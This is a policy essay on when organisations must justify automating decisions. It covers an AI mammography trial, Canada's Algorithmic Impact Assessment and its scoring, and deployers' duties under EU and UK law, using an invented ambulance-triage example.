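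An organisation can lose expertise without laying anyone off. The Polish colonoscopy study suggested that doctors may lose skill while they work with AI, and an organisation that stops hiring beginners will eventually run out of experts. In a survey of 110 heads of human resources, Gartner (2026) found that 22% knew of at least one leader in their organisation who had stopped hiring for entry-level roles because of AI. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, describes a company that decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could query its databases themselves with AI. Juniors learn what to question in the results by writing and defending those queries. An ambulance service could make the same mistake by giving the agent all the simple calls that new handlers learn on.

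Scale is another reason for caution, because a faulty update affects every call at once. If 20 services of the same size used the same agent, the three-week fault would cause about 230 extra misses. The extra misses also add up for as long as the fault goes unnoticed. In a single service, they would cancel the agent's yearly reduction of 60 misses after about 16 weeks.

An AI system's faults can go unnoticed in routine use. Sánchez cites a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when an outside evaluation found it weak. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But human errors can last much longer. Sunstein points out that we know how much judges overweight the current charge only because researchers built an algorithm to compare them with. So the risk of error at scale is a strong argument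 for close monitoring, but a weaker one for leaving people in charge.

A lower error rate doesn't settle who should answer for the errors. Sánchez notes that when a doctor makes a mistake, an identified, licensed person can be held responsible, whereas responsibility for an AI system's mistake is spread across its developer, deployer and user. Calo and Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that legislatures give agencies great power because they trust the agencies' expertise, so an agency that hands its judgment to software weakens the case for giving it that power. This argument is stronger for a welfare office weighing what is fair than for a control room trying to recognise heart attacks, where expertise matters mainly because it saves lives.

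Finally, some people want a human to decide, whatever the statistics, though they may be fewer than one might expect. The survey research in *In Praise of Computation* (2025) found people about equally divided between choosing a human and choosing an algorithm across a range of settings. Many shifted towards the algorithm once they learned something about it, though many others kept their original view. The preference for a human deserves weight, but a service that keeps unaided handlers for this reason should be open about the consequence, which in the example is about 50 more missed emergencies a year than with the agent.

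### A trial that could meet a demanding duty

Swedish researchers have produced the evidence on breast screening that a strict duty would demand, although deployers sometimes object that nobody could produce such evidence. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening supported by AI.

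*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier safety analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the trial's methods. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of the scans at each level. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more, but radiologists first read the image without the marks. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read.

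The AI therefore replaced the second radiologist on about nine mammograms in ten, and it chose which ones. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and radiologists decided which women to call back for more tests, though they had instructions to recall the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are missed at screening and diagnosed before the next one. This is a demanding measure because software that flagged more harmless growths would increase the number of cancers found at screening without reducing the number that emerged later. Before the trial began, the researchers set the standard that AI-supported screening must have at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. The table combines their results with workload figures from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance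 and characteristics of breast cancer*, and interval cancer counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
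| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening caught more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no more false alarms. Its rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 18% higher. ecancer reported that the AI reduced these cancers, but the trial didn't establish that. It showed that the rate was very unlikely to be more than 20% higher, so the AI narrowly met the standard.

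A hospital that wanted to use the same software in the same way could build a strong justification on this trial, but it would have to show that its circumstances were similar. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, the radiologists were mostly experienced, and the researchers did not record race or ethnicity. Sánchez adds that they did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). A hospital could not use the trial to justify removing the last radiologist. Gommers told ecancer that the trial "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

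Such evidence also takes time. The first women joined the trial in April 2021, and the main result appeared in January 2026. Banning any use of AI until a trial like this was complete would cause the delay that Sunstein's side worries about. The Swedish researchers reduced the danger by checking safety after about 80,000 women had enrolled. They had set a minimum of three cancers found per 1,000 women, and the AI-supported group was at 6.1. A justification duty could allow deployment in stages with similar safety checks.

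The trial used two radiologists as its comparison, which was a high bar. In Danish data from 2014 to 2018, the first reader caught 63.7% of cancers and double reading caught 73.9%, according to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*. Software that caught 68% would look better than current practice in a clinic with one reader, but worse in a clinic with two.

Even after choosing what to compare AI with, someone has to weigh different kinds of error. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study, AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the first human reader found 7.54. But the AI would have recalled 6.5% of women, compared with the reader's 5.5%. For every 10,000 women, that means about 18 more cancers found and about 100 more women called back. A hospital could reasonably accept or refuse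 that trade, but it should give its reasons.

### Employers that have reversed the burden

Some companies already require teams to justify hiring people. In a March 2025 memo, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told teams that before asking for more staff they "must demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI", as Fortune (2025) reported. In April, the language-learning company Duolingo said in a memo, which Willison (2025) reproduced, that teams would get new posts only if they could not automate more of their work.

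Other employers have similar rules. Information Age reported a 2025 survey in which 17% of 1,030 business leaders said managers had to prove that AI could not do a job before filling it. The survey came from a procurement software company and covered people in charge of spending on suppliers, so the figure for employers in general may be quite different. In March 2025 Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, introduced a version in government, under which civil servants should not spend substantive time on a task that AI can do "better, quicker and to the same high quality and standard", according to Computer Weekly's *Will Whitehall withstand Starmer's AI revolution*. Starmer's rule at least requires a comparison of quality, whereas under Shopify's the only test is whether AI can get the job done.

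Duolingo soon softened its position. In May 2025 its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said the company was still hiring at the same speed as before (Fortune, 2025). Munis (2026) reports in *‘I’m not going to force you’* that by April 2026 the company had also stopped judging employees on how much they used AI.

In 2026 the same preference for AI has shown up in hiring plans, where managers can act on it without a formal rule. Neely describes interviews that Anthropic, the AI company, conducted at 58 of its American business customers. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described eliminating a job that someone held. About a third of the reductions came from leaving posts empty after people resigned. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after it deployed an agent to check documents against its approval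 rules. The interviews are a small sample of one vendor's customers, but they show a gap that lawmakers would need to close. A duty that applied only when an organisation replaced its staff would miss an ambulance service that fired no one but stopped filling vacancies and gave the agent a few more calls each month.

Shopify's rule is a poor model for safety-relevant decisions. If a marketing team relies on AI that isn't good enough, most of the harm falls on Shopify, which has every reason to notice, whereas an ambulance service that makes the same mistake harms its callers. The rule is also hard to satisfy honestly. Forrester's *What You Can Learn From Shopify’s CEO’s Memo On Workforce AI* objects, "You can't prove a negative." No team can show that every possible use of AI would fail, and a deployer would have the same trouble proving that no better alternative to its agent exists.

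### What a symmetrical duty would ask

A symmetrical duty would require an organisation to defend whichever arrangement it chose, including the one it already had. To avoid Forrester's problem, the law could name the alternatives the organisation must compare. For the ambulance service, these might be its present staff, the agent alone, staff assisted by the agent, and the larger staff it could hire for the same money. The service would measure all of them on the same calls and count both missed emergencies and false alarms. Many organisations would first have to find out how often their own staff make mistakes.

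The law could not sensibly require a justification for every decision left to people. It could reasonably require one when there is strong evidence from a similar setting that another arrangement does much better. After the Swedish trial, for example, a breast-screening programme that kept two radiologists on every scan would have to explain why, and past practice alone would not be a sufficient reason. The programme might answer that its radiologists are less experienced or that it uses different machines, and either could be a good reason to run a local test first.

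Both sides would face the same questions, but they would not always need the same amount of evidence. An organisation should have to provide more when its choice is harder to undo, which is usually when it wants to automate. It would need less if it kept enough trained staff to take over again. A service that wanted to test an agent on a few calls while keeping its handlers would need much less evidence than one that planned to close the control room.

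Enforcing the other half of the duty would be difficult. A regulator can demand the paperwork for a new system by its launch date, but a decision to leave things alone has no such date. The people harmed by that decision are also hard to find. A woman whose cancer two radiologists missed will probably never learn that software might have caught it, so she is unlikely to complain that the hospital didn't buy it. Regular reviews of the most dangerous decisions would help by setting a date by which the organisation had to answer. The ambulance service could still keep its handlers working alone, but a named manager would have to sign a statement that they miss 160 emergencies a year and explain why the service had not adopted an arrangement that would miss 80.

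## How does Canada make departments give reasons for automation?

Since 2023, Canadian federal departments have had to publish their reasons for automating a decision before they launch the system. They must state whether they considered alternatives without automation and, if so, why they preferred to automate. Few governments ask for these reasons so directly, and some of the answers are available to read.

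The questions are part of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (AIA), a scored questionnaire that departments must complete under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers that sets rules for the civil service, and the Secretariat is its staff.

### The directive and its four levels

The directive took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. It covers simple rules-based programs as well as machine learning. It would probably have covered Robodebt, because that scheme replaced compliance officers' judgment about whether someone owed money. The directive binds only the federal government, so it does not apply to private companies or to the provinces and cities that run hospitals and ambulance services. It also exempts watchdogs that report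 to Parliament, such as the Auditor General.

A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, early enough to change its plans, and again before launch. It has to publish only the second version, which it completes after building the system, and the 2023 text of the directive sets no minimum time between publication and launch.

The score places each project at one of four levels. These are the main requirements at each level in the 2023 text:

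| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Likely effects of the decision | Little or none, brief | Moderate, short-term | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Who may decide | The system alone | The system alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
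| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | Notice and published details of the system |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Special approval before launch | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

At Level IV, ministers outside the department can refuse approval. At Level III, approval comes from the deputy head, the department's own most senior official.

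Peer review is the main outside check below that. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department chooses the reviewers, who may be academics, contractors, civil society researchers or other government officials. They check the questionnaire against the evidence, and stop if they find an error the department needs to correct. Their report goes to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, who considers it before the system launches. The department can reject a recommendation if it explains why.

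The guide suggests giving reviewers the department's reasons for automating. But its list of things to assess, which runs from data quality to staff training, does not include whether the department should automate the decision at all. Reviewers also confirm that a department has scored its project correctly, but a project that the department scores at Level I, the lowest level, needs no reviewer, so a mistaken Level I score could go unchecked.

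### Why the reasons became questions on a form

For its first four years, the directive did not require departments to justify automation. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies pointed this out in a consultation paper, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, which gave the views of the Secretariat's AI policy staff, not the government's official position. The questionnaire then let a department tick motives such as lower costs but did not ask why the department needed automation to serve its clients. Bitar and colleagues thought some departments were adopting AI because it was popular, without a clear need. A government briefing for 2019–20 had found that about 80% of federal institutions were exploring AI, with more than 300 projects at various stages.

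They drew a better approach from the Privacy Commissioner's principles for contact-tracing apps during the pandemic, which required an app to be necessary for a specific purpose, tailored to it and likely to work. A similar rule would have required a department to show that automating a decision met all three conditions before going ahead.

Bitar and colleagues thought it would be "difficult to define and consistently apply general criteria" for justified automation, so they preferred questions for project leaders to reflect on and answer. They hoped the published answers would start a discussion about the merits of automation. Courts might also use the answers when reviewing whether a department had respected someone's procedural rights.

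Their worry is partly justified, since a good reason for automating fishing licences may be a poor one for automating asylum decisions. But the questionnaire already makes officials grade effects on people's dignity and autonomy from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", which can't be much easier to do consistently. The Secretariat could also have demanded evidence without defining a good enough reason. For instance, it could have required departments to attach test results and a comparison with their staff's current performance, and let readers judge.

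The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat added the questions in amendments that took effect on 25 April 2023. According to its *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), departments also had to publish the questionnaire and the findings of any peer review before launching a system. Some had published their questionnaires only after the system was running. The amendments also extended the directive to decisions about the government's own employees, such as hiring and security screening. Departments had until April 2024 to bring existing systems into compliance.

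A second set of amendments, on 24 June 2025, strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, now has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, up from 51 and 34 in an earlier edition.

The section on reasons has twelve questions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). In shortened form, they are:

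1. What is motivating the team to automate? (The options are to reduce a backlog, improve decisions, cut costs, do what people could not do in a reasonable time, use innovative approaches, or something else.)
2. Which client needs will the system address, and how did the department identify them?
3. What good will it do for clients and Canadian society?
4. Will it be slightly, moderately or very effective in meeting those needs?
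5. How will the department confine the system to those needs?
6. What trade-offs between clients' interests and the programme's objectives did the department consider?
7. What improvements does the department expect?
8. What are its current indicators, service standards or targets?
9. How well does it perform against them now?
10. How will the system change that performance?
11. Did the department consider non-automated alternatives and, if so, why did it prefer automation?
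12. What would happen if it did not deploy the system?

Questions 8 to 10 improve on the earlier version, which suggested only that departments might mention indicators and targets when describing the expected benefits. A department that answers the new questions properly will give readers a baseline for judging the software.

Elsewhere in the questionnaire, a department must disclose whether the system will make assessments that need judgment or discretion, which was Green's first concern. It must also state whether a non-automated fallback would be available in a long outage, and whether clients, journalists or auditors have raised problems with the existing service. To a small extent, that last question makes the department account for its present arrangement as well as the new one.

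But "use innovative approaches" is an acceptable motive, even though Bitar and colleagues had worried about departments automating because it was popular. The question about alternatives is also too narrow, because it covers only non-automated ones. In the invented ambulance example, staff assisted by the agent did better than the agent alone, but the service could answer all twelve questions without comparing the two.

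### How the answers become a score

The current Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page divides the 65 risk questions into six areas:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including reasons for automation | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

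The 41 mitigation questions cover what the department has done about the risks, such as consulting outsiders, testing data for bias, keeping an audit trail and setting up a way to challenge decisions. They are worth up to 77 points, and a department that earns at least 62 (80%) can deduct 15% from its risk score.

Suppose the ambulance service were a federal department and its agent scored 90 of 169 risk points, or 53%. The agent would be at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the service also earned 62 mitigation points, it would deduct 13.5 from the risk score, leaving 76.5, or 45%. That would move the agent to Level II, where it may decide alone without the deputy head's approval. The service could therefore be allowed to remove its call handlers from the decision partly because it keeps good records.

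The deduction can also keep a project out of Level IV, the top level. Level IV starts at about 129 points, but a project with full credit for mitigation could score as many as 149 before the deduction and still stay in Level III. It would then not need approval from the Treasury Board, the only body outside the department with the power to refuse it.

One sentence on the official page seems to contradict this, because it states that implementing mitigation measures "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project". The most likely explanation is that it refers to different measures. The sentence follows a passage about the safeguards that each level triggers, such as peer review and training. A department cannot lower its level just by carrying those out, but the mitigation it reports in the questionnaire does affect its score. The Government of Canada's *aia eia js*, a public description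 of the tool's code, supports this reading by referring to an assessment "combining raw impact score and mitigation score". The page does not explicitly state that the reduced score sets the level, but the deduction would have little purpose otherwise.

The reasons for automating hardly affect the result. They share the project area's 22 points, 13% of the total, with questions about matters like disability barriers and legal authority. The area has only ten scored questions, but the section on reasons alone has twelve questions, so some of those must carry no points. The points only add to the risk score, so at worst a department's answers will push its project up a level and bring stricter safeguards, and even a weak answer won't lead to a refusal.

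The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This makes sense for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, a department that has never looked into a danger can score the same as one that has ruled it out.

### One paragraph, six answers

Employment and Social Development Canada, which is responsible for unemployment benefits, used the questionnaire for a machine-learning system that helps it recalculate claims. New information about a claimant, such as an employer's record of their work, can show the department has paid too much or too little. It has faced about 300,000 of these recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic.

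The department trained a model to sort old claims by whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the claims in the last group and have officers work on the rest. Officers check a random sample of the claims marked as unchanged, and recalculate any claim that a client asks about. This is a sensible purpose, because spending less time confirming correct payments gives officers more time for people who are owed money.

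The reasons in Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* are much weaker than the idea. One paragraph, about reducing the backlog and letting officers focus on important cases, answers six different questions:

- what public benefits the department expects;
- what improvements automation will bring;
- why it preferred automation to the alternatives;
- why the effects of the decision will be reversible and brief;
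- why the effects on people's rights and freedoms will be small;
- why the effects on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy will be small.

A backlog gives a department a reason to act, but it doesn't show that claimants' rights are safe. The paragraph doesn't name the alternatives the department considered, so nobody can tell whether hiring more officers was one of them. The department uses a second paragraph, about letting officers focus on the claims that matter, to explain both why the system will not harm people's health and why it will not harm the environment.

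One answer does contain evidence. The department reports that the model correctly identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%", and that the worst outcome would be to miss someone entitled to more money. The 90% could mean two things. If 90% of the claims the model marks as unchanged really are unchanged, 10,000 of every 100,000 claims the department closes will be wrong, apart from any that officers catch. If the model instead finds 90% of the claims that are truly unchanged, the figure doesn't measure how many underpaid people the model misses.

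A peer reviewer would probably have asked which it was, but the system scored only 30 points, 18 of them for its data, which put it at Level I, where no peer review is required. The department had answered that the stakes were not very high, that its clients were not particularly vulnerable and that it faced no trade-offs. Its reasons for automating added two points, both for stating that it could not deliver the service in a timely or efficient manner without the system. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the version of the tool the department used takes at least 35 minutes to complete.

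### A more careful form, and the people it affects

Canada's immigration department gave better answers about the system that sorts visitor visa applications from abroad. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's published documents with what applicants said online.

The system sorts applications by complexity and can find straightforward applicants eligible. Only officers can refuse an applicant, and they also screen those the system has found eligible before making a final decision. Officers do not see the system's rules or analysis, which should keep it from influencing their judgment.

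The immigration department also rated the effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", but it gave reasons specific to its system. It said the system only sorts applications, automates only favourable findings and follows the criteria in immigration law. A lawyer could check or dispute those claims, but could not do that with a paragraph about a backlog.

Because the system was at Level II, the National Research Council, a federal research agency, also peer-reviewed it. The reviewers praised the method but recommended experimenting with more complex models, such as neural networks. The department kept its decision tree, which reaches a result through a series of simple tests, because it was easier to explain. The reviewers and the department exchanged reasons about a design choice, but they did not address whether the department should have automated the work.

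Das and colleagues found that even this form gave little information about which facts the model uses, how it defines complexity or how the sorting affects what happens to an application. The department described processes for testing bias and data quality, but much of the supporting material was not public. Only nine of the risk questions asked for a long written answer. The 2025 revision tried to correct this by giving departments more space to explain.

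To learn how applicants saw the process, the researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. About 5% fell into groups about visitor visas. One person wrote that a friend had reported C$1,500 for a four-hour stopover but was refused a transit visa because of insufficient funds, and asked, "Is this not enough?" Another had seen the official processing time rise from around 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman whose parents had been refused visas asked whether to apply again before the birth.

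These posts can't establish what the sorting system did, because officers issue the refusals, unhappy applicants have more reason to post than satisfied ones, and few people know how the system classified them. But the posts do suggest that the assessment underrated the harm of delay. A system that sorts applications mainly affects who waits, and it speeds up simple cases while complicated ones may continue to wait. Even if the department is right that its final decisions are fair, it could still overlook what the delay does to a family.

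### How many departments comply

Departments had published only five questionnaires by the time of the third review, for which the government held consultations in 2022. Bitar and colleagues attributed this to the pandemic and the directive's limited reach over older systems, and suggested that many institutions may not have known about the directive. Kaye reports in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that the total had reached 22 by August 2024, with nearly half from the immigration department.

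The government can impose consequences for breaking the directive, from extra training to financial penalties for individuals. However, the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone by the time of the third review. Departments also do not have to work with the Secretariat's AI team when they fill in the questionnaire.

In November 2025 the government released its first public register of AI systems, which lists 409 systems in 42 organisations. Comparing that total with the 22 questionnaires does not show how often departments follow the directive, because the two totals count different things. Many entries on the register are tools for translation, search or drafting, which may play no part in decisions about individuals. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that 44% of the systems were still in development, and a department does not have to publish its questionnaire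 until just before launch. The directive also covers rules-based programs that would not normally appear on a register of AI.

The register is not an independent check either, because officials compiled it partly from the questionnaires. They also used other existing records, such as answers to parliamentary questions, and described the result as an early version.

The directive covers software that helps a government officer decide someone's benefit claim, so the gap can't be dismissed just because 86% of the listed systems are for government employees. Measuring compliance would require knowing how many systems in use help to decide individual cases, and the register doesn't include that number. Das and colleagues noticed few completed assessments among its entries. They also cite a university project that found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated government tools, or about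 12. Some of the others were probably exempt, but the share is low enough to suggest that departments have failed to assess systems they should have.

The Chinook tool shows how much depends on definitions. Immigration officers have used it since 2018 to view condensed summaries of applications, and lawyers have blamed it for generic refusals. The department maintains that Chinook is an Excel-based tool and not AI, though it affects what an officer sees before making a decision. Das and colleagues could not find it in the register under that name, and it was in use before the directive's cut-off date for new systems.

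Entries that do exist often omit what a reader needs to judge the decision to automate. The border agency's Fuzzy Search draws on 28 banks of personal data to flag travellers and goods that may pose a high risk. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers review those flags. Across the register, they found much more about efficiency and technical capabilities than about staff training, uncertainty or the judgment officers have to exercise.

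Benoit Deshaies, an official who co-wrote the third review, told Kaye that the questionnaires had improved over five years, though their quality still varied. Many early ones came from IT departments, whose staff may have known little about law or human rights. Dawn Hall, who also co-wrote the review, said that involving people from several disciplines had improved the immigration department's assessments. Deshaies and Hall were judging their own programme, but they had been frank about its faults in the review, and the visa form is consistent with Hall's account.

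William Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticised the process, also saw progress when the immigration department published an analysis of how a system that helps process young people's work permits affected different groups. He called this "unheard of in terms of public disclosure". Lawyers had requested such documents before with little success, and this one helped them discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the system categorises applicants. They learned this from the supplementary analysis, which departments rarely publish, and not from the department's stated reasons for automating.

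## What must deployers show under European and British law?

Canada asks departments directly why they prefer automation to the alternatives. Deployers in the EU and Britain don't have to answer a single question like this, but other rules may require them to give some of the same reasons. Courts can test whether a public body has interfered with people's rights more than it needed to, data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone, and British judges can rule that a system is irrational. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will also require some deployers to write their own assessment.

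### The proportionality test

When a public body interferes with someone's rights, a court may apply a *proportionality test*. The measure must have a legitimate aim, be able to achieve it, be necessary, and do enough good to justify the harm to the people it affects. The ambulance service from the earlier example would have to show that its agent meets all four requirements.

The service would start by stating its aim. Missing fewer emergencies and answering calls sooner are both plainly legitimate aims. The wording matters because the rest of the test measures the agent against it. If the service defines its aim as answering more calls without hiring anyone, it rules out a larger staff before comparing any alternatives.

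The next test is suitability, which requires that the agent can achieve the aim. In the invented figures, the present staff miss 160 life-threatening calls a year and the agent would miss 100, so it passes. This test is fairly easy to pass, since the agent has to help but doesn't have to be the best option.

Necessity is harder to show, because the service has to consider whether something less intrusive would work as well. Staff assisted by the agent would miss only 80 calls, and a person would still decide each one. On those figures, letting the agent decide alone is unnecessary. The service could still show necessity with evidence that its handlers ignored good advice in trials, or that it could not afford to keep all its handlers.

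Finally, the service must weigh the benefit against the harm, including who suffers it. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 life-threatening calls come from people who speak little English. The staff miss 16 of these, the same 8% as for everyone else. The agent misses 40 of them but only 60 of the other 1,800, for a total of 100. Using the agent would mean 60 fewer missed emergencies overall, but 24 more among people who already struggle to be understood. The service would have to justify that trade-off or keep human handlers for those calls.

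A deployer that answered all this in writing before launch would have met a demanding duty to justify the deployment. But the proportionality test usually comes up only after someone has sued. Even then, British courts apply it only in some cases, according to Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025). More often they look for an unfair procedure, a lack of legal power or a decision that no reasonable official could have made.

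### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which binds companies as well as public bodies, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Sales lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the right broadly, including in a 2023 ruling on credit scoring.

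A deployer can use these exceptions without explaining why it wants to automate. For example, a lender whose customers have consented does not have to show that its software assesses them better than its staff did. The ambulance service could hardly rely on the consent of someone having a heart attack, so it would probably need a law authorising the agent. The legislature could choose whether to require reasons.

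Data protection law also requires a *data protection impact assessment* (DPIA) before high-risk processing of personal data. The deployer must address necessity and proportionality in this assessment, but as they apply to its use of data. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form from a Catalan data protection network, has a heading for the "necessity and proportionality of the processing". Nearby headings include the purpose and legal basis of the processing, the amount and accuracy of the data, and how long the deployer keeps it.

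The ambulance service could complete that part well without justifying its choice of an agent over a human. It might explain that the agent needs to hear callers' symptoms, collects nothing irrelevant and deletes recordings after a set period. A human call handler hears the same symptoms and types them into the same database, so the service could give nearly identical answers if a human decided who got an ambulance.

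A determined assessor could go further and argue that having an AI system analyse someone's voice is unnecessary if handlers could do as well without it. To find out, the service would have to compare how handlers do with and without the system. But an assessor who concentrates on data could reasonably stop well before that comparison.

### The AI Act's impact assessment

The EU's AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to write a *fundamental rights impact assessment* (FRIA) before first using them. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists six requirements for the assessment. The right-hand column shows how the ambulance service might meet them.

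| What the deployer must set out | What the ambulance service might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | The agent questions callers, classifies each call and sends ambulances |
| For how long and how often it will use the system | On every emergency call for three years |
| Who is likely to be affected | Callers and patients, including people who speak little English |
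| The specific risks of harm to them | The agent may miss heart attacks, and may misunderstand some accents |
| How people will oversee the system, following the provider's instructions | A supervisor monitors the calls and can take over |
| What it will do if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | A manager investigates each missed emergency and answers complaints |

A service that has to name the people at risk may realise that it never tested the agent on callers with strong accents, and delay the launch until it has. But the service could complete every row without revealing how many emergencies its staff miss now, or whether it considered giving them the agent as an assistant.

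The assessment also has no row for benefits. Readers would see the risks but have no benefits to weigh them against, so they could not carry out the balancing stage of a proportionality test. This is unfair to deployers of good systems and lenient towards deployers of bad ones. If the agent would spare 60 people a year a missed diagnosis, the assessment would include that only if the service chose to add it.

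In the row on oversight, the service has to describe its arrangements but doesn't have to provide the evidence Green wanted that they work. It could meet this requirement by reporting that a supervisor watches thirty calls at once.

The EU AI Act's duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. It also covers companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, recounts how the duty became this narrow. The European Commission's original proposal did not require an assessment. The European Parliament added one for every deployer of a high-risk system, member states objected, and the negotiators settled on public bodies and a few others.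 An ordinary private employer that uses AI to sift job applications therefore does not have to carry one out, although the Act treats hiring as high-risk.

A deployer must send its completed form to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks AI products, but doesn't have to wait for approval. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment or one by the system's provider. This saves work, but a company that sells triage software is unlikely to conclude that its customers should keep using human call handlers instead.

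The Act is much stricter with police who use biometric systems to identify suspects in recorded footage. They must usually get authorisation from a court or another authority whose decisions are binding, within 48 hours at the latest, and must limit each use to what is "strictly necessary" to investigate a specific crime. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. EU lawmakers were evidently able to require proof of necessity and give an authority the power to refuse, but they chose not to do so for agencies that automate welfare or emergency calls.

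### The freedom not to deploy

The AI Act does not oblige public bodies to use AI. But a company that had certified its triage software might argue that a city had no right to reject it, because national measures that keep products out of a market face scrutiny under EU law. Gill-Pedro explains why this argument should fail.

The Act sets a single standard for providers across the EU, so member states can't demand more of them. A national regulator can order a dangerous system off the market, but the provider can challenge the order in court. The regulator would probably then have to show that the order was necessary and proportionate, a requirement that protects the software. If the provider had followed official EU standards, the law would also presume that its system complied.

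A public body that decides not to deploy a system is in a different position because it is a customer. Gill-Pedro compares its decision to the "selling arrangements" in *Keck*, a 1993 case in which the Court of Justice distinguished rules about a product from rules about how shops sell it. National rules on shop opening hours may reduce sales, but EU law allows them if they treat domestic and foreign goods alike. Similarly, a Swedish university can serve more vegetarian meals without consulting the meat producers' association.

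The same reasoning would let public bodies write longer assessments than the Act requires, or assess systems it doesn't cover. Gill-Pedro's example is a council that wants to check whether a spam filter might discard emails from people who are suicidal. The filter is minimal-risk and needs no FRIA, but the council may write one anyway. It could also add the questions the FRIA leaves out, about why it wants to automate and what else it considered. On this view the FRIA is a minimum, and member states and their public authorities still decide whether to deploy.

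The Court of Justice has not ruled on this, and the Act's first recital suggests the opposite. It says the Act prevents member states from restricting the "use" of AI unless the Act explicitly allows it. Gill-Pedro replies that one authority's choice is not such a restriction, but accepts that the answer could change if authorities coordinated their choices to protect domestic suppliers, or if a state banned a system completely. A national law that made every hospital justify automation would fall between one authority's choice and a complete ban. It would probably be safer legally if it applied only to public bodies and treated all suppliers alike. A separate exception covers private employers, because the Act lets states adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI.

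This freedom is useful to an authority that has doubts, but it also lets an authority that mainly wants to cut its budget do the minimum.

### The position in late 2026

Deployers were due to begin writing FRIAs on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed that duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. It came into force six days before the original date, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The deadline for high-risk AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028.

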